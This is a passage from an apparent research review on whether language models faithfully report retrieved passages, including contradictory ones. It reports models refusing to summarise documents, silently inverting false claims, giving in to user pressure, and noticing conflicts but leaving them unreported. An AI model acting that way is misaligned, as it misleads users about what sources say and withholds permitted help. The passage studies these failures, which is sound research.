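For four models, the researchers could test versions saved at successive stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. In the last stage, it is rewarded for replies that a program can verify as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the FaithGap in percentage points after each stage, when the models answer without reasoning.

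| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The jump came at DPO, and the last training stage changed little. DPO also changed the type of failure. On misinformation and stereotypes, Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 6.2% of the opposing claims before DPO and 46.9% after it, while the share it softened rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

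Zahraei and colleagues attribute much of this to safety training. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without safety examples. Removing the examples cut the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on misinformation and stereotypes, but raised it from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics. Safety examples contribute to the gap on sensitive topics, but most of that gap remained without them. The filter may have missed some safety examples, or ordinary preference data may already teach models to favour true statements over accurate reports of false ones.

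#### The effect of chain-of-thought

Another condition added an instruction to think step by step about what the document claims before summarising it. The judge graded only the summary. The gap widened for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. It widened most for Llama 3.1 70B, from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

With reasoning, Claude's gap between opposing and confirming documents barely changed, but its faithful share fell substantially on both, to 10.3% on opposing documents and 42.4% on confirming ones. It often concluded that a document was fabricated or a parody and described it that way instead of summarising it. The researchers had made up the documents, so this behaviour suggests that part of the result is a reaction to artificial text.

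Tests on real text support that reading. Seven models summarised 328 health-misinformation posts from Reddit, and reasoning reduced their average unfaithfulness from 40.9% to 30.5%. Silent inversion almost disappeared, with 2 cases in 4,592 replies. The posts had no confirming versions, so their FaithGap can't be computed, but the results show that chain-of-thought doesn't always make models less faithful.

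#### What the gap counts as failure

This measure counts a refusal as a failure, although a refusal misleads nobody about the document. Claude refused in 19.4% of its direct replies to opposing documents, which accounts for more than half of its failures. If refusals counted as acceptable, Claude's gap would shrink to about 13 points, well below GPT-4o's. The finding that the strongest models are the least faithful therefore depends partly on counting refusals as failures. The gap also grows with model size within the Llama family, but refusals don't explain that growth because Llama 3.1 70B rarely refused.

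The judge's instructions also treated softened claims as failures, and listed "according to the document" as a softening phrase. Yet Rashkin and colleagues built their test of attribution on almost exactly that phrase, and it is a natural way to report a claim that one has reason to doubt. This matters most for the results with reasoning, where softened claims accounted for 18.0 of the 20.3 percentage points by which Llama 3.1 8B fell short on opposing documents.

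A single model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged all the outputs. Five people labelled 100 of them, and their majority label for whether a summary was faithful matched the model's every time. However, the sample was small, and because the annotators used the same rubric as the model, their agreement cannot show whether the rubric is too strict.

Each model produced only one summary per document in each condition, so a difference of two or three points between models may be noise. With 940 pairs, this is a minor problem for the main finding, and the difference between confirming and opposing documents was statistically significant for every checkpoint.

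### Too credulous or too resistant

Models accepted trials of mustard gas in one study and declined to report a false claim in the other. Only two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B, appeared in the same version in both studies, and their gaps on FaithConflict were fairly small. The choice of models may therefore explain some of the contrast. Differences between the tests probably explain the rest, although neither study varied these separately.

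MedCounterFact and FaithConflict require different kinds of output. In MedCounterFact, a model compares two groups of patients and can answer "lower" without having to write that mustard gas treats anything. A FaithConflict summary has to state the false claim in a full sentence, which is much closer to what safety training discourages.

The models' learned knowledge also affects the two tests differently. Training texts contain many statements that vaccines do not alter human DNA, so a document that claims they do contradicts what the models have learned. The models have no such learned answer to how a ladder compares with standard care in a particular trial. The near-zero gaps on contested matters fit this explanation, as do results from diagnosis. *MedEinst*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, compiled 5,383 pairs of cases in which altered findings in the second case change the correct diagnosis.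 Frontier models did well on the ordinary cases but often failed to change the diagnosis for the altered ones. Models can evidently resist medical evidence too when a familiar pattern suggests another answer.

Faithfulness also varied by topic, and the failures were more concentrated than the overall gaps suggest. Claude faithfully summarised 87.5% of the opposing documents on health and science misinformation, but only 25.2% of those that stereotyped groups of people. It therefore mostly reported what the document stated on the kind of claim closest to MedCounterFact. GPT-4o's rates were closer together, at 64.4% and 58.9%.

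The two studies disagree less about what a model should do. FaithConflict accepts a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer, and the disclaimer would supply the warning that Mo and colleagues found missing. Few of the models wrote such replies often. Among the open models, Gemma-3 27B did so most often, for 24.4% of opposing documents on misinformation and stereotypes.

### Pressure from the user

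A user can also pull a model's answer away from the passage. Suppose the customer with opened, working earphones writes, "I'm sure you take these back, your manager told me so." Under the policy, the answer is still no.

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, using the US National Climate Assessment, an official report that gives a confidence level for each finding. They asked 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to rate the confidence level of 770 claims as very high, high, medium or low. The models saw either the claim alone or the claim with up to three further texts: the evidence for it, the gaps in the research, and the report authors' explanation of their confidence. In some conditions, the user also stated a wrong level, questioned the right one, or cited leading climate scientists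 who disagreed with it. The wrong level was always towards the far end of the scale from the right one.

Koneru and colleagues read the probability that each model gave to the four answer letters and took the highest as its answer, so even models trained to reason could not do so in this test. They also used a score that penalises distant errors more heavily. If the correct level is "very high", the penalty is 1 point for putting all the probability on "high" and 3 points for putting it all on "low".

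Given only the claim, Mistral-7B chose the right level 52.9% of the time under a neutral prompt and 4.3% when the user cited scientists. Adding the evidence raised the second figure to 38.1%, and adding all three texts raised it to 58.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, citing scientists lowered the score only from 31.8% to 28.3%, while a question such as "Are you sure?" lowered it to 14.7%. In the Llama and Gemma families, however, adding the research gaps tended to make models give in to the user more easily, perhaps because an admission of uncertainty makes the user's objection look better founded.

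The largest drops are weak evidence about faithfulness because they occur when the model has no supporting passage. A model that has only a claim and a report of what experts think could reasonably give weight to the experts. Mistral's neutral scores are also lower than a model would get by always answering "high", which is the correct level for 53.9% of the claims. The result with all three texts is stronger evidence. The authors' explanation normally includes the confidence level, yet Mistral still got it wrong in about four out of ten cases under pressure. It is an open question how larger current models would do with time to reason.

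A model that never changed its answer would be no better. If the customer pasted in a newer policy page that allowed the return of opened earphones, the assistant should take it into account. The test instructions in *BeliefScope* (2026) tell the model to revise its judgement when new case evidence changes what the facts support, but not merely because someone expresses authority, urgency or a preferred conclusion. The manager's remark is a harder case, because it is partly pressure and partly evidence about what the shop actually does.

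## What counts as a faithful answer when passages contradict each other

A customer asks whether they can return an unopened kettle on day 20. P1 allows it and P4 does not. If a faithful answer were simply one that follows logically from the passages, any answer would be faithful, not just "yes" or "no", because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

### From a contradiction to any conclusion

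Let K be the statement that the customer may return the kettle on day 20. Let M be any other statement, for example that the shop gives away free kettles. M then follows in three lines:

1. K, which follows from P1.
2. K or M, which follows from line 1 because an "or" statement is true if either part is true.
3. M, which follows from line 2 because P4 rules out K.

The same steps prove that the shop does not give away free kettles. Logicians call this explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, last revised April 2026), William of Soissons discovered an argument of this kind in the twelfth century, but explosive logic became standard only towards the end of the nineteenth. A logic without explosion is called "paraconsistent".

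The definition of faithfulness used so far avoids the problem because it relies on what a careful reader would believe, and no careful reader would conclude from P1 and P4 that kettles are free. But it doesn't settle what that reader would accept about the kettle.

Whether two passages conflict also depends on the question. P1 and P4 both allow the customer to return a kettle on day 10, but they disagree about days 15 to 30. Only P4 explicitly rules out a return on day 40, though most readers would take P1 to rule it out too. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who accepts both passages as premises can derive any answer to any question, including that returns are banned on day 10. A useful definition of faithfulness has to limit the effect of a contradiction to the questions on which the passages disagree.

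### Consistent selections of passages

Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, start from the consistent parts of a contradictory set of premises. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent selection of these premises that would become contradictory if any other premise from the set were added. Only P1 and P4 are relevant to an unopened kettle, so the maximal consistent subsets here are {P1} and {P4}. An additional passage about opening hours would belong to both.

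A "weak" consequence follows from at least one maximal consistent subset. Under this permissive standard, the assistant may answer either "yes", which follows from {P1}, or "no", which follows from {P4}. An "inevitable" consequence follows from every maximal consistent subset. This cautious standard allows neither answer, but it does allow "you can return the kettle on day 10" and "the return period is either 30 days or 14". The second statement is allowed because each passage implies one half of it. The free-kettle claim follows from neither subset, so both standards avoid explosion.

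Rescher and Manor found inevitable consequence too narrow and weak consequence too broad, because weak consequence can include statements that contradict each other. Some common ways of scoring answers have the same problem. A grader who accepts a claim if any passage supports it would accept both "yes" and "no" about the kettle, even within the same answer.

Later logicians added further versions. *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens, 2003) lists five. One of them, the C-based relation, uses only the subsets with the most members. If three pages gave a period of 30 days and one gave 14, the answer would be 30 days. This amounts to a majority vote, which is reasonable if the pages are independent but much less so if two of the three agreeing pages were copied from the other.

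### Belnap's four values

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions from what several sources have told it. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) lists the four possibilities for any statement: the computer has been told only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither. One can find which applies by collecting the sources that say the statement is true and those that say it is false.

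| Claim | Sources for | Sources against | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer may return the kettle on day 10 | P1, P4 | none | told true |
| The customer may return the kettle on day 20 | P1 | P4 | both |
| The customer may return the kettle on day 40 | none | P1, P4 | told false |
| The shop wraps gifts | none | none | neither |

The values record what the sources contain, so a statement can be "told true" without being true. This makes the values better suited to judging faithfulness than factual accuracy. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) also distinguishes "neither" from "told false", because a statement that no source has affirmed has not necessarily been denied by one. If an assistant finds nothing about gift wrapping, it should not tell the customer that the shop doesn't offer it.

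The four values block explosion at its last step. Suppose K has the value "both" and M is told false. "K or M" counts as told true because K does, and "not K" also counts as told true. But M does not count as told true, so line 3 no longer follows. David Lewis explains the failure the same way in *Logic For Equivocators*.

The drawback of this repair is that Belnap's logic disallows the step in line 3 everywhere, even though the step is often useful. Suppose the assistant reads a rule as "either the item is not faulty or the customer may return it", and knows that the item is faulty. It cannot conclude that the customer may return the item, even if no passage disagrees. Adaptive logics, which Batens pioneered, avoid this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they allow such steps by default and withdraw them where a contradiction turns up. An assistant that reasoned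 this way could apply the shop's rules normally and would have to withhold conclusions only about the kettle.

The four values, like the labels "support" and "contradict", do not distinguish a conflict from an exception. For example, the claim that opened, working earphones can be returned on day 10 gets the value "both", although the right answer is no.

### Ranking the sources

Rescher and Manor themselves took a middle course between the two standards. They preferred some maximal consistent subsets to others and accepted whatever follows from all the preferred ones. With passages, the obvious grounds for preferring some to others are date and authority.

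In *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, Roos (2024) treats premises as assumptions ranked by reliability and uses the ranking only when someone derives a contradiction. The reasoner then drops the lowest-ranked of the clashing premises. If no single premise ranks lowest, the reasoner considers dropping each one that has no other ranked below it. For example, if P1 came from the shop's current terms and P4 from an old blog post, the assistant would drop P4 and answer yes. But P4 has no date and nothing ranks either passage above the other, so the assistant has to consider dropping each, which leads back to the cautious result.

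Johnson and Shapiro (1999), in *Incorporating Source Credibility Issues into Belief Revision*, added the sources and a ranking of them to the computer's knowledge base, making the ranking part of the information from which the computer reasons. They did this to help a user who finds a contradiction retract the less plausible belief first.

Language models also favour some sources when nobody has given them an order. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models of the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, most of which date from 2024. Each model saw two tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, building or product, and had to choose between the two values. The researchers read off the probabilities of the two answer letters, so the models could not reason first. They then named a fictional source for each table and measured the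 change:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

A positive value means that table A's source increased the model's preference for table A's answer more than table B's source did for table B's answer. Across models, the overall order of preference was government, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government and newspapers to both private individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference, much as a repeated claim can win the C-based vote.

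Without sources, nothing in the tables favoured either value. Most models still usually picked one when they had a third option, "Can't be answered". The average probability of abstaining ranged from 0.2% for OLMo-2 32B to 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B.

An answer that relies on a preference learned in training for one source over another, without saying so, goes beyond what the passages support, unless the prompt specifies which sources to prefer. For example, it is sensible to trust a registry office over an anonymous account, but the passages themselves may give no reason to do so.

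### Attributing each claim to its source

The assistant can also describe the conflict without resolving it: "One page allows returns for 30 days, but an undated help page allows only 14." Both halves of this answer accurately report the passages, and they do not contradict each other.

The first formal paraconsistent logic, published by the Polish logician Jaśkowski in 1948, works on this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a model of a discussion in which each participant may be consistent but the participants disagree. A statement holds in the discussion if it is true according to at least one participant. If P1 and P4 are the participants, K holds and so does "not K". But "K and not K" does not hold, and neither does the claim about the free kettle, because neither is true according to P1 or P4. This is close to Rashkin and colleagues' test for attribution,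 which puts "According to P" before a claim, except that here each passage gets its own prefix.

Attributing each figure to its page tells the customer that the pages disagree, but not whether to bring the kettle back. It can also mislead. If ten pages gave 30 days and one contained an obvious misprint, giving both figures equal prominence would make the policy seem less certain than it is.

A reasonable standard for faithfulness is that the assistant can state outright whatever holds on every consistent reading of the passages (their cautious consequences) and should attribute each remaining claim to its source. A good reply about the kettle would be "You can return it up to day 14. After that, our pages conflict. One allows 30 days, and an undated help page allows 14." This also gives a customer who is still deciding a safe deadline.

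### The CONFLICTS study

These logical repairs don't take into account why the passages disagree. Cattan and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, argued in June 2025 that the right answer depends on the reason for the disagreement. They divided search results into five categories, specified the kind of answer each calls for, and built a dataset called CONFLICTS.

| Category | Queries | Expected answer | Example |
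|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer, without hedging | When did the Titanic set sail? |
| Complementary information | 115 | A single answer that combines the partial ones | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | A neutral summary of the opposing views | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? |
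| Outdated information | 62 | The most recent answer, with older ones optional | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? |
| Misinformation | 5 | The correct answer, ignoring the false source | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? |

#### Complementary information and real conflict

Sources can give different answers without contradicting each other. Buses may be faster than cars in one city and slower in another, so a source that favours buses and one that favours cars can both be right. Cattan and colleagues separate complementary information from real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. If P1 covered online orders and P4 covered purchases in the shop's branches, the two periods would pass this test. The assistant should then answer that the period depends on where the customer bought the kettle, rather than report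 a disagreement.

In this scheme, answers that differ only in precision, such as "April 1912" and "10 April 1912", do not count as conflicting. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) classes such answers as a type of conflict, so reported rates of conflict depend on which categories the researchers used.

#### Queries and annotation

The 458 queries came from existing collections that the researchers expected to produce conflicts, so the proportions in the table don't show how often each problem occurs in ordinary searches. Of the queries, 162 were disputed yes-or-no questions, 146 had answers that depend on place or time, 95 concerned fast-changing facts and 55 were unambiguous. Each query had about nine Google results. For each result, the model received the web address, title, search snippet, publication date if available, and the most relevant 512 tokens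 of the page.

Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query separately and discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. To save reading time, the annotators also saw an answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated from each result alone, which they were told to treat only as a hint. They wrote down the correct answer when a query had only one. They could label a conflict "Other" if it fitted no category, but never did.

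#### Prompting conditions and results

The researchers compared four prompts, all of which required citations:

- The plain prompt gave the model the query and search results and asked for an answer.
- The two-step prompt had the model predict the category, then answer with that prediction in its input.
- The joint prompt described all five categories and asked for a category and an answer together.
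- The oracle prompt supplied the annotators' category.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, as judge, decided whether each answer was of the expected kind. The table gives the percentage that passed.

| Model | Plain | Two-step | Joint | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
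| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |

Only the thinking version of Gemini reasoned at length before answering, but the two-step and joint prompts asked every model to explain its choice of category, which is a short form of reasoning. Supplying the true category added 24 points on average over the plain prompt. Predicted categories helped less, partly because the predictions were often wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model at predicting categories, matched the annotators on 65.3% of queries.

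With the plain prompt, the search results supported between 90.5% and 98.5% of the factual sentences in the answers. The scores in the table can still be much lower because support for a sentence is a permissive test. For example, one answer about *Prison Break* said the season premiered on April 4, 2017 and "was released" on May 30. Each date had a source, but the second source was wrong, and the answer presented the dates as compatible instead of giving only one.

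The overall figures hide large differences between categories. These are the scores for the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with outdated information and misinformation combined:

| Prompt | Conflicting opinions | No conflict | Complementary information | Outdated or false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36.2 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 74.2 |
| Two-step | 73.3 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 75.8 |
| Joint | 69.8 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
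| Oracle | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.7 | 80.3 |

When opinions conflicted, the model tended to present only one side, or to present several with a strong bias towards one. Such questions account for about 13 of the 21 points the model gained from being told the true category. When there was no conflict, it made the opposite mistake by hedging or offering several possible answers. The two-step and joint prompts made that worse, presumably because they encouraged the model to look for disagreement.

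#### A partial repeat in 2026

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) repeated parts of the study on 406 of the queries. Predicting the category was still hard. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 70.0% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 66.7% at its default one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 61.3% of the time without reasoning.

The scores for answers changed much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash again served as both answerer and judge, using the plain prompt without reasoning to answer, but its judging instructions were somewhat different. It passed 87.9% of the answers, compared with 65.7% in 2025. Supplying the true category raised the rate to 95.3%, a gain of 7.4 points, compared with 22.3 in the original study. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge, the gain was 5.7 points. For disputed questions, 82.4% of answers given with the plain prompt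 passed, compared with 36.2% in the original study, so the low original score may be due in large part to a strict judge.

It is unclear which judge is closer to the truth. The 2025 judge matched human labels on 89 of 100 answers and the 2026 judge on 92 of 100, yet their results for the same model differed widely. The true category helped in both studies, but the 24-point average is not a reliable measure of how much. Neither judge saw the search results, so they could check whether an answer presented a debate but not whether the debate was in the sources.

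### Grounds for preferring one passage

In the first three categories, a reader can work out the expected answer from the passages by stating what they agree on, combining them or describing the dispute. For outdated information and misinformation, the model has to choose between passages, and the passages may contain no basis for that choice.

In the kettle question, P4 may be an old rule that P1 replaced, in which case the assistant should follow P1. P4 may instead be a mistake that was never the shop's policy, in which case the assistant should ignore it. It may also apply only to purchases in a branch, which would make the two passages complementary. Nothing in the four passages supports one of these explanations over the others, and none of the five categories covers a factual conflict that the reader cannot resolve.

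Telling outdated information from false information also often requires facts that are not in the passages. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* distinguishes them by whether each piece of evidence was true at some time. For misinformation, its dataset records the accuracy of each piece in separate metadata, and someone has to know the facts to write that label. The classification prompt in CONFLICTS uses a query about the capital of Israel as an example of misinformation, treating a source that names Jerusalem as correct and one that names Tel Aviv as false. Many governments do not recognise Jerusalem as the capital, so another annotator might have chosen "conflicting opinions", and the two search results alone could not show which label was right.

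The expected behaviour in these two categories therefore depends partly on factual accuracy. A model that reports both *Prison Break* dates with their sources may be faithful and still fail. The problem affects 67 of the 458 queries, so it doesn't undermine the study as a whole. Supplying the true category helped least here, raising the score only from 74.2% to 80.3%, possibly because the category indicates that some source is outdated but not which one.

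#### Dates and provenance as premises

One reply is that a passage's date and origin can be premises like any other. CONFLICTS includes web addresses and publication dates in the model's input, so a model that relies on the newest page is using information it was given. If P1 were dated March 2026 and P4 were dated 2019, the assistant could answer yes and give its reason: "The current page, from March 2026, allows 30 days. An older page gave 14."

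Besides the dates, the assistant needs the principle that a shop's newer policy replaces its older one, which neither page states. It seems fair to treat this principle as part of understanding what a policy page is, but the case is borderline. The principle also doesn't hold for every kind of text, since a recent blog post doesn't replace an older medical trial. The shop can remove the doubt by adding an instruction such as "if pages disagree, follow the one with the latest date", which makes the principle part of the input.

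Models may also depend less on publication dates than one would expect. When Khatri and colleagues removed every date from the search results, neither Gemini 3.8 Flash nor any of 11 cheaper classifiers became significantly worse at predicting the category. The models probably recognised outdated pages from phrases such as "former" and "as of". Those phrases are in the passages, so relying on them is faithful. The test measured only category prediction, not whether a model then picked the newer answer.

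The reply works less well for misinformation. Sometimes another passage exposes the error. In the *Prison Break* example, one result gives the season's premiere as April 4 and its finale as May 30, so a careful reader can see that the false source has confused the last episode with the first. More often the only clue is that the other pages disagree. To test such cases, Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries without conflict and altered one result in each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a little reasoning, labelled 52.1% of them as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the unaltered versions. Even a model that detected all of them would be relying on the majority, which can be wrong when pages copy from each other.

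Information about where the passages came from can help when it is available. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the five categories and adds a source-quality label for each document, based on its web address. It also lets the model refuse when the documents are insufficient. However, one of its scores gives credit only if the model adopts the correct answer as its own conclusion, not if it quotes the answer or attributes it to a source. That is fair when the passages contain grounds for a choice, as the dated version of P1 and P4 does, and the assistant could state the 30-day period as its own answer. Applied to the undated kettle question, the same rule would reward a guess over an accurate report of the disagreement.

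## How models respond to passages that contradict each other

Models given contradictory passages rarely report the conflict unless told to look for one. They usually answer from one passage and leave the other out.

### How often search results disagree

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, ran 1,510 factual questions through Google and paid people to read up to ten search snippets for each. An earlier dataset had marked all the questions as unambiguous, so each should have had a single answer. The snippets gave at least two different answers for about 25% of the questions, and at least three for 10%. A search for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, for example, returned both June 2003 and July 2011.

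The definition of conflict behind this figure is deliberately broad. Suppose a person or a model φ answers a question q from each snippet separately, so that snippet cᵢ gives the answer

aᵢ = φ(q, cᵢ)

The snippets conflict if any two of these answers differ, so a snippet that only seems to answer the question counts too. If one snippet gave the shop's return period and another gave its repair period, a hurried reader could take two different answers from them. Snippets also lack context, which made Toyota's dates look contradictory to Cattan and colleagues. So 25% probably overestimates how often full pages really contradict each other. The labels are also somewhat noisy. Only one annotator labelled each question, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether there was a conflict had a kappa of 0.615.

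ConfRAG, a dataset presented at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026, has a much higher rate of conflict, at 57.2% of 1,814 questions. The choice of questions alone could produce a large difference. In the data of Liu, Ning and colleagues, about 20% of "who" questions led to conflicting snippets, compared with almost 40% of "how" questions. The unit of measurement also matters. The much lower rate of 1.4% for Google's AI Overviews is a share of claims rather than questions, and it covers only pages that the summaries cited. A shop would have to check its own pages to find out how often they disagree.

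Models also gave more wrong answers when passages conflicted. Liu, Ning and colleagues showed three models from 2024 one worked example and told them to answer in as few words as possible. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the annotators' answer.

| Model | Snippets agree | Snippets conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.1 | 42.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1 | 35.8 |
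| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Asking the models to explain before answering, a short form of reasoning, raised Claude's score on the conflicting cases to 40.1% and lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 38.7%. Scores on these cases may be lower partly because questions that produce conflicting snippets are harder anyway. Exact-match scoring also gives no credit to a reply that reports the disagreement, so these scores measure factual accuracy and are weak evidence about faithfulness.

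### Answering from one side

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) gives credit for reporting a disagreement. Its 253 test cases come from Wikipedia articles that editors had tagged as contradicting themselves or each other. Each case has a question, two contradictory passages and the answer that follows from each passage. In one case, one passage says that two monks know the recipe for Chartreuse and the other says three. In 36% of the cases, the reader has to work something out to see the contradiction. For example, one passage gives a number of survivors from the sinking of the *Lusitania* that conflicts with the number obtained from the other passage by subtracting 1,195 from 1,959.

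A reply was correct only if it gave both answers, made clear that they conflict and favoured neither. This is close to the standard suggested for the kettle. The researchers graded replies from five models on 48 of the cases by hand. With a single passage in the prompt, the models answered correctly 83% to 98% of the time. With both passages, they almost never did, although a prompt that told them to pay attention to contradictions helped:

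| Model | Correct, ordinary prompt (%) | Correct, told to heed contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3 | 10.4 |

Most other replies were graded "partially correct", which covers replies that give only one of the answers and replies that give both but favour one. The second kind still reveals the disagreement, so the table understates how often the models mentioned it. The sample is also small, and GPT-4 Turbo's improvement amounts to two cases. Llama 3's gain is much larger, but it came mostly from explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On contradictions that required some inference, its score rose only from 5.9% to 17.6%. All five models date from 2024 or earlier and none was trained to reason before answering, so these figures are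 out of date.

#### Two names in a long text

Newer models behave the same way. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two conflicting sentences in a collection of real news articles. One sentence might name John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of the band Cinderfax, and the other might name John Ashwren. The band and both singers are invented, so the models couldn't answer from what they learned in training. The texts ran from about 1,000 to 25,000 words and mixed two of five languages (Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish). Twelve models, most of them small, then had to name the vocalist. Those trained to reason used their lowest reasoning setting.

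GPT-5.2, the newest and strongest of the twelve models, gave a single name in all 2,400 of its replies to the short bilingual texts. With the longest texts, it gave both names 13 times. Some smaller models often found neither name in the long texts, but they rarely gave both.

However, the prompt ended with an instruction to answer with only the person's full name, so a model that followed it could not mention a second name. Östling and Kurfalı therefore repeated part of the test without that instruction. The table shows how many replies out of 3,000 contained both names, whether the texts were in one language or two.

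| Model and length of text | With the name-only instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 |
| GPT-5-nano, 1,000 words | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-5-nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 |

Most conflicts still go unmentioned, so Östling and Kurfalı conclude that the pattern stays the same. But for GPT-5.2 the share of replies with both names rose from almost nothing to 37%, so the instruction explains a large part of the main result. It doesn't explain the other 1,887 replies, in which the model could have given both names but didn't.

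The name-only result still matters in practice, because programs that extract facts from documents often require a bare name or number, and the people who use the output then don't learn that the documents also gave a different answer. If the assistant had to fill in a field called "return period (days)" on the shop's website, it would presumably enter just 30 or just 14.

A few of the test sentences are also weaker contradictions than they look. For example, two articles published eight days apart name different chief executives of the same company. The articles could both be correct if the company changed its chief executive, though a careful reader would still want to know about the two names.

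### Noticing a conflict without reporting it

A model that doesn't mention a conflict may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and given one answer anyway. These failures need different remedies, because simply asking the model to report conflicts is likely to help only with the second.

Models report contradictions much more often when asked directly to look for them. According to Östling and Kurfalı, a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues found that the best models identified about 60% of inserted contradictions when they could reason and were explicitly asked to find them. Lee and colleagues gave five models pairs of passages from *WikiContradict* and asked whether they conflicted. GPT-4o-mini found the conflict in 82.5% of the pairs and Llama 3.1 70B in 78.8%. The older Llama 3 had reported the conflict in only 10.4% of its ordinary answers. The models and the selection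 of cases differ, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect of asking directly, but inability to detect contradictions clearly explains only part of the failure to report them.

*Silent Arbitration* (November 2026) measured this gap within the same models, but with conflicting instructions instead of conflicting passages. It told models to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked whether both could be satisfied together, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of replies. When doing an ordinary task under those instructions, they acknowledged it in 22%, mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible in 36%, and showed no sign of it in 42%. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, and Gemini Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention the conflict unprompted. It seems reasonable to expect a similar gap with passages, but the percentages may differ because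 models may be more inclined to follow instructions than to agree with documents.

#### Separate signals for choosing and disclosing

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, looked inside two very small models, Qwen 0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, for the point at which each settles on one of two conflicting documents. The document pairs came from FaithEval's inconsistent task. In one pair, one document gives 1996 as the release year of the first Pokémon game and the other gives 1989. Even when told to describe any disagreement before answering, Qwen mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 replies. For the Pokémon pair, it answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict.

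As a model processes text, each of its layers holds a vector of activations for every token. Assefa and Cho averaged these vectors over replies that used document 2 (μ₂) and over replies that used document 1 (μ₁), then took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ₂ − μ₁) / ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖

The position of a new reply along v showed almost perfectly which document Qwen was using. This is not very surprising, because the vectors came from the tokens in which the model was writing its answer. Changing the activations also changed the answer, which is better evidence. Qwen normally used document 2 in 51.5% of cases. Pushing the activations along v raised this to 74.7%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing them in a random direction had almost no effect.

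Whether a model discloses a conflict seems to depend on a different signal, which was clearest in a later layer and before the reply began. Assefa and Cho took 109 cases in which Qwen had ignored the instruction to describe the conflict. When they strengthened the disclosure signal and weakened the pull towards a one-sided answer, Qwen mentioned the conflict in 46 of them. So the model can choose a document without also being led to report the conflict. It is unknown whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger. The disclosure experiment worked on only one model, and pushing Gemma along its own version of v changed its answers far less often.

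### What decides which passage wins

People choosing between conflicting sources often go with the majority. When Liu, Ning and colleagues asked their annotators why they had preferred one answer, the most common reason was that most snippets supported it. Annotators also often cited trust in the source and their own common sense, and less often the date of publication. A person could state and defend any of these reasons, even though some go beyond the passages.

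#### Relevance and signs of credibility

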